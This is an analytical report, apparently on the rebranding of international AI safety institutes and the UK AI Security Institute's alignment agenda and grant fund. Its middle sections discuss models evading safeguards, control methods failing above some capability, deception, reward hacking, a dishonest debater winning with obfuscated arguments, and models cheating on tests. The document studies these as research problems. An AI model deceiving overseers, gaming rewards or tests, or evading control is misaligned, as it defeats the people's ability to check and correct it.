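Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US, which was the first chair. Their mission statement set out four areas of work: research, testing, guidance and the inclusion of countries at different stages of development. The members wanted a shared technical understanding of safety risks and how to reduce them.

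Thirteen months later, after a meeting in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It presents reliable testing as a source of public trust, and trust as a condition of adoption. The announcement does not use the word "risk" or mention reducing it. Of the three renamings, this one departs furthest from the original stated aim, at least on paper.

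UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from February 2026, was the network's first paper under the new name. It records the members' agreement that evaluators should specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test. An evaluator who decides afterwards what a score means can present a weak result as reassuring or an ordinary one as alarming. The members also agreed that evaluators should check records of what the model did during a test, and test in different languages because safeguards may work better in some than in others.

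Participants did not agree on how flexible a template for reporting results should be. A strict template makes results easier to compare, but it may not suit evaluations as different as a question set and a simulated cyber-attack. The paper also left open whether an evaluation needs a risk model, an account of how what is measured could lead to real-world harm. Some participants pointed out that not every evaluation measures risk. The change of name matters most here, because a network for measurement can treat a risk model as optional, which a safety institute could hardly do.

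In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes. The guidance is for independent evaluators. It covers choosing a test, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at the level the test requires, and keeping proper logs. Three members also published their own answers to questions from February:

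- Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system, in a realistic setting, instead of the model alone.
- Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation's aims and methods, while withholding dangerous test material and details of successful jailbreaks.
- France's advised evaluators with limited resources to ask first what decision a test will inform, and which results would change it.

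The French advice at least raises the question of who would act on a warning, but it binds no government or company.

Rost writes that the network "has frayed as the United States withdrew from joint testing commitments", and supports this with a 2025 statement about the British renaming by the AI Now Institute, a research group. As a general claim it is wrong, because the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026. The US was also still a member of the network that month, and the network's guidance built on the American centre's draft. The claim could be right in a narrower sense if the US stayed out of some of the tests that several members run together, but Rost gives no example. Rost's point that neither the US nor the UK signed the declaration at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 is better supported.

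### A change of priorities or a way to survive

A month after Lutnick's announcement, Carvao argued that the new American name was "no accident" and that the government had moved from long-term risk reduction and public accountability to innovation, speed and global competitiveness. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie gave the opposite view for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". A stronger version of that view is that the new names protected the technical work, because ministers who disliked talk of AI safety could support the same tests as security or standards work.

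The work that the institutes dropped, added and kept is better evidence of how they changed than their announcements. Carvao is right that their priorities changed, not just their names. Britain stopped treating bias as a priority, and the American centre took on duties that no safety institute would have needed, such as opposing foreign regulation. But the American government probably had not simply lost interest in dangerous capabilities, since it signed up three more developers for testing before release.

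The idea that the new name was meant to protect the institute fits the US better than the UK. The American institute was part of a policy that the new president had just repudiated, and it kept its main tests. No official has said that the name was chosen for this purpose, so the motive remains a guess. The British institute needed less protection, since the government that renamed it was also giving it new work. If the new name did protect the American centre, it protected its tests much better than its independence, since it did not keep the centre's directors in their posts or its reports public.

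## The UK institute's move into alignment research

On 11 March 2025, a month after it changed its name, the UK institute announced that it would expand its work on reducing AI risks as well as measuring them. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warned that the gap between what AI systems can do and what anyone can do to make them safe was "growing fast". The institute had promised alignment research in 2023 and 2024, but it spent its first year mainly on tests. Now it was hiring for what it called its solutions teams. It had also just opened a Challenge Fund, which offered outside researchers between £50,000 and £200,000 per project, according to the AI Security Institute's *Grants*.

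In its March statement, the institute argues for alignment research on the grounds that other protections have limits. Developers design safeguards against human misuse, not against a model that is trying to get round them. The institute also studies control, which means limiting the harm a system can do even if its aims are bad. But it believes that current control methods stop working reliably above some level of capability, because people can no longer check what the system is doing. Beyond that level, safety would depend on the system not attempting harm.

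The statement doesn't define that level, and probably nobody knows where it is. The institute's evidence that safeguards were weak came from tests with human attackers. The argument still shows a problem with relying on early warnings. If a test showed that a model would evade its restraints, and nobody knew how to build one that wouldn't, a government could do little except ask the company to withhold it.

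### From a safety case to a research problem

The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, explains how the institute planned to work on alignment. The institute started from the premise that no known method reliably prevents a sufficiently capable AI system from getting round its safeguards and causing harm. It chose to concentrate first on honesty, because a deceptive system could hide the information people need to judge whether it is safe. People could also use an honest system to help with the rest of alignment research without fear of sabotage. Honesty would not be enough, however, because an honest AI system doing research can still be wrong.

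The alignment team first sketches a safety case for a system that does not yet exist. The main claim is that the system is honest, at least on some subjects. The researchers then work out which smaller claims would have to be true and what evidence would support each one. Where evidence is missing, there is a research problem they can pass to specialists.

One such problem is that a safety case needs a way to find the situations that would make a model behave maliciously. A model might answer honestly in every situation its trainers tried and still behave badly in one they didn't think of. Stating this problem separately lets people who study the inside of models work on it without decoding an entire network. Others can meanwhile improve how people supervise AI, assuming that someone will solve the first problem. The risk of dividing the work this way is that the whole argument fails if any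 part of it does.

The March statement named three problems that alignment methods must solve between them:

- how to reward good behaviour on tasks that people cannot easily judge, which researchers call scalable oversight;
- how to make sure that the errors left over after training do not form a pattern that works against people's intentions;
- how to get full effort from the AI systems that help people supervise other AI systems.

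To make progress on these, the institute hopes to use what it calls asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a claim about a system holds if a process such as training has converged, which roughly means that further training would bring no improvement. Theorists supply the proof, and other researchers look for reasons to believe that training converges. Such a guarantee is weaker than a formal proof that a particular finished model obeys a specification, but stronger than evidence from experiments alone, whose results may not carry over to new situations.

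In a statement published by the AI Security Institute, Andrea Lincoln, a computer scientist at Boston University who advises the institute's alignment fund, argues for seeking proofs because a solution has to be robust to optimisation pressure. Training searches for whatever earns the highest reward, so if a method has a loophole, training may well find it even if no experimenter has.

### The obfuscated-arguments problem

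The institute's main example is debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, now its chief scientist, proposed with colleagues in 2018. Two AI debaters argue for different answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. The judge does not need to be able to answer the original question, because the debaters break the argument into smaller and smaller claims until they reach one the judge can check. If an honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument, honesty is the winning strategy. Theorists could then hope to prove that a system trained this way until it converges will be honest.

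The obfuscated-arguments problem threatens that proof. A dishonest debater can build an argument in polynomial time that an honest debater would need exponential time to refute. Exponential time grows much faster than polynomial time as a problem gets bigger, and soon becomes impractical.

Suppose a dishonest debater's argument for a false answer rests on two claims, each of which rests on two more, and so on for 30 rounds. The debate follows only one branch, so the dishonest debater has to produce only 30 pairs of claims. But the full argument would end in more than a billion small claims, a number that doubles with each extra round, and the flaw could be in any of them. The honest debater may know that the answer is false without knowing which branch to challenge. If it picks a sound branch, the judge checks the last claim, finds it true and rewards the wrong side.

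Training could then converge and still produce a system that wins debates by being confusing. The institute was optimistic about finding a solution, but expected that it might need strict assumptions about stability, roughly that small errors in the steps don't overturn the conclusion. It planned to look for ways to relax those assumptions. It also wanted to test whether obfuscated arguments appear in practice, since they might be possible in theory but rare.

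Debate has other weaknesses. If human judges are consistently wrong about something, they will reward the wrong answer however well the debaters argue. Training may also fail to converge because a model never tries some actions and so never discovers the best ones. Continued training during use could keep a system honest on average, but in a high-stakes setting a single dishonest answer may cause harm. The institute suggested combining many answers so that nobody relies on just one, but acknowledged that it would need a more robust method.

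A capability test measures only what one finished model can do, so testers have to start again when the next comes out. An asymptotic guarantee would apply to every model that a given method had trained to convergence, perhaps including models too capable for people to test well. Such guarantees are still mostly a research goal, though, while governments can already learn something about real models from tests. The institute also needs experiments to check whether its theory applies to real systems, so the two kinds of work overlap.

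Irving is pessimistic about the existing alternatives. Nathan Labenz, who hosts the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*, interviewed him and summarised his views in *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. According to Labenz, Irving thinks the theory of machine learning is at an early stage and nobody should be very confident about how AI will develop. He sees most of the bad behaviour that models have recently shown as forms of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what its trainers wanted. Nobody has a theoretical or practical solution to reward hacking.

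Irving also thinks that current safety techniques could all fail at once, for the same underlying reasons. Developers often rely on several imperfect protections together. Three protections that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only one time in a thousand if their failures were independent, but the rate could be close to one in ten if they shared a weakness. Irving is optimistic that researchers can solve the main problems eventually, and the institute wants to fund work in information theory, complexity theory and game theory that might give stronger guarantees. This theoretical work may not produce results in time. The institute seems to have recognised this, since its agenda anticipated moving beyond asymptotic guarantees as it found promising alternatives.

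### The Alignment Project

Most of the institute's outside funding for this work goes through the Alignment Project, launched on 30 July 2025. The UK government's announcement, *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*, put the initial funding at over £15 million and quoted Irving calling alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time". The backers included Canada's AI Safety Institute, two British public research funders, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million. Amazon Web Services offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, and private investors offered venture capital for companies trying to turn alignment research into products.

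The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* defines the scope with two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The institute wanted applicants who had never worked on AI safety, and it arranged more detailed questions by academic discipline so that a mathematician or psychologist could go straight to the relevant ones.

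The fund was large for its field at launch. Its £15 million was worth about \$20 million, though this was not an annual sum. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest philanthropic funder and also Transformer's main funder, had spent about \$12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in the previous year. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder and one of the fund's backers, had committed much more, £59 million, to its own programme on safeguarded AI.

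The first awards came on 20 February 2026. By then, OpenAI, Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and several others had joined the coalition, and the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave the new funding total as £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60 projects from eight countries.

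One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so people can follow the reasoning. The developers train the checker to have as little agency, or tendency to pursue goals, as possible. The system also tracks where its web data came from and how trustworthy it is.

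The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT lead a project on mechanism design, the study of how rules and incentives shape behaviour. They and their colleagues are modelling how an AI system adapts to its users' preferences over time. They are also studying what happens when designers can choose what a system remembers and forgets, which employers cannot do with human workers.

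Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are working on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers can produce strong models, but it is hard to predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. A method called Energy Conserving Descent should make the outcomes follow a known probability distribution. The researchers will test it at a larger scale and see whether they can use it to steer training towards aligned solutions. This project is the most directly relevant of the three to asymptotic guarantees, which depend on knowing which solutions training will reach.

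In February the government and the AI Security Institute both said that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August the institute's site, *The Alignment Project*, carried a notice that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although the institute expected to offer other academic grants. The notice gave no reason. The site also listed no findings from the first 60 projects, which is unsurprising six months after the awards. Grant holders must submit a final report when they finish, and the institute will check whether they did the agreed work.

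The institute's view of the problem has hardly changed. In late November 2026 its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as writing that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend. They also found no reliable evidence that current techniques could make more capable systems safe. The Straits Times reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (*Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

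The research agenda had said much the same 18 months earlier. It is too soon to blame the funded projects for the delay, but it matters because AI companies now use their own models to develop the next ones. According to Faisal, the institute noted that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Theoretical research that takes years may be finished only after the systems it was meant for have been built.

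### The scale of the change

If the 60 projects share £27 million, the average grant is £450,000, more than twice the maximum from the Challenge Fund. That could pay for a few researchers for a couple of years, but it is far too little to train a frontier model. The average is approximate because the government described the £27 million as available in February, while the institute's site later described it as awarded. Neither makes clear whether the total includes the computing credits.

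Alignment is a smaller part of the AI Security Institute's spending than the size of the £27 million fund suggests. The fund equals about 41% of the institute's annual budget, which its *About* gives as £66 million. But the fund was a single round that the institute pays out as projects meet their milestones, and much of the money came from other organisations, including about a fifth from OpenAI. The announcements do not give the institute's own contribution. If it paid half and the projects lasted two years, its share would be about £7 million a year, or around a tenth of its budget.

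The institute reports more than 100 technical staff, but its description of itself doesn't show how staff or spending are split between testing and solutions. Other evidence suggests that testing still comes first. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Adam Beaumont, then the institute's director, listed ten achievements. The first five were about test results, the science and tools of testing, or vulnerabilities that testers had found and helped to fix, and the sixth was investment in outside research.

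Ministers also seem to value the institute mainly for its tests. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute in October, more than four times the alignment fund. The Treasury justified the money by citing the institute's testing, research and work on technical standards. Some of it may go to alignment, which could count as research, but the announcement doesn't mention alignment.

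The same package did fund other ways of reducing risk, with £165 million for biosecurity, including detecting biological threats and developing medical countermeasures, and £60 million for cyber defences. These measures are meant to protect the country from what people may do with AI, and would do little to make the AI systems themselves behave as intended.

### Money from the companies being tested

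OpenAI and Anthropic help pay for the Alignment Project, and the institute tests both companies' models. The institute might go easier on a company that funds its work. Companies might also steer alignment research towards questions that suit them, such as how to make products more reliable, and away from questions whose answers could delay a release.

The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* explains how the institute chose which proposals to fund. Reviewers first judged whether a proposal was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team was likely to deliver it. Shortlisted applicants then spent four weeks improving their proposals with advice from an expert, called a "research sponsor", and a panel independent of these sponsors made the final assessment. This rule keeps the advisers from judging work they helped to write, but it does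 not separate the panel from the companies that provide the money.

Each funder could also review and score applications by its own criteria. The guidance doesn't explain how the institute would combine those scores with the panel's, so a company could have had some influence over which projects received its money. The first-stage criteria also included industry's needs, which is reasonable because alignment methods will do little good unless the companies that build the most advanced models can use them.

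Bengio's position raises a similar question, because he sits on the fund's advisory board and LawZero, which he founded, received a grant. The government says the board guides the project, and nothing in the guidance suggests that its members choose the winners. Such overlaps are also hard to avoid in a small field. But the guidance has no rule for advisers with an interest in an application, and adding one would be easy.

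So far there is little sign that OpenAI's money has made the institute more lenient towards the company. The £5.6 million equals less than a tenth of the institute's annual budget, and OpenAI has much more leverage through its power to refuse access to its models. Five months after the government announced the contribution, the institute published its findings on cheating in tests, in which an OpenAI model had the highest reported rate. The institute has also published the full list of grant recipients, so outsiders can see what kind of research the fund supports.

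The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested a compulsory levy on AI companies to pay for regulation. Such a levy would remove more of the worry, because a company could neither choose the projects nor threaten to stop paying. The government still relies on voluntary contributions, which are getting larger. Its new biosecurity laboratory will receive up to £200 million in credits for using AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic, over 35 times what OpenAI gave to the alignment fund.
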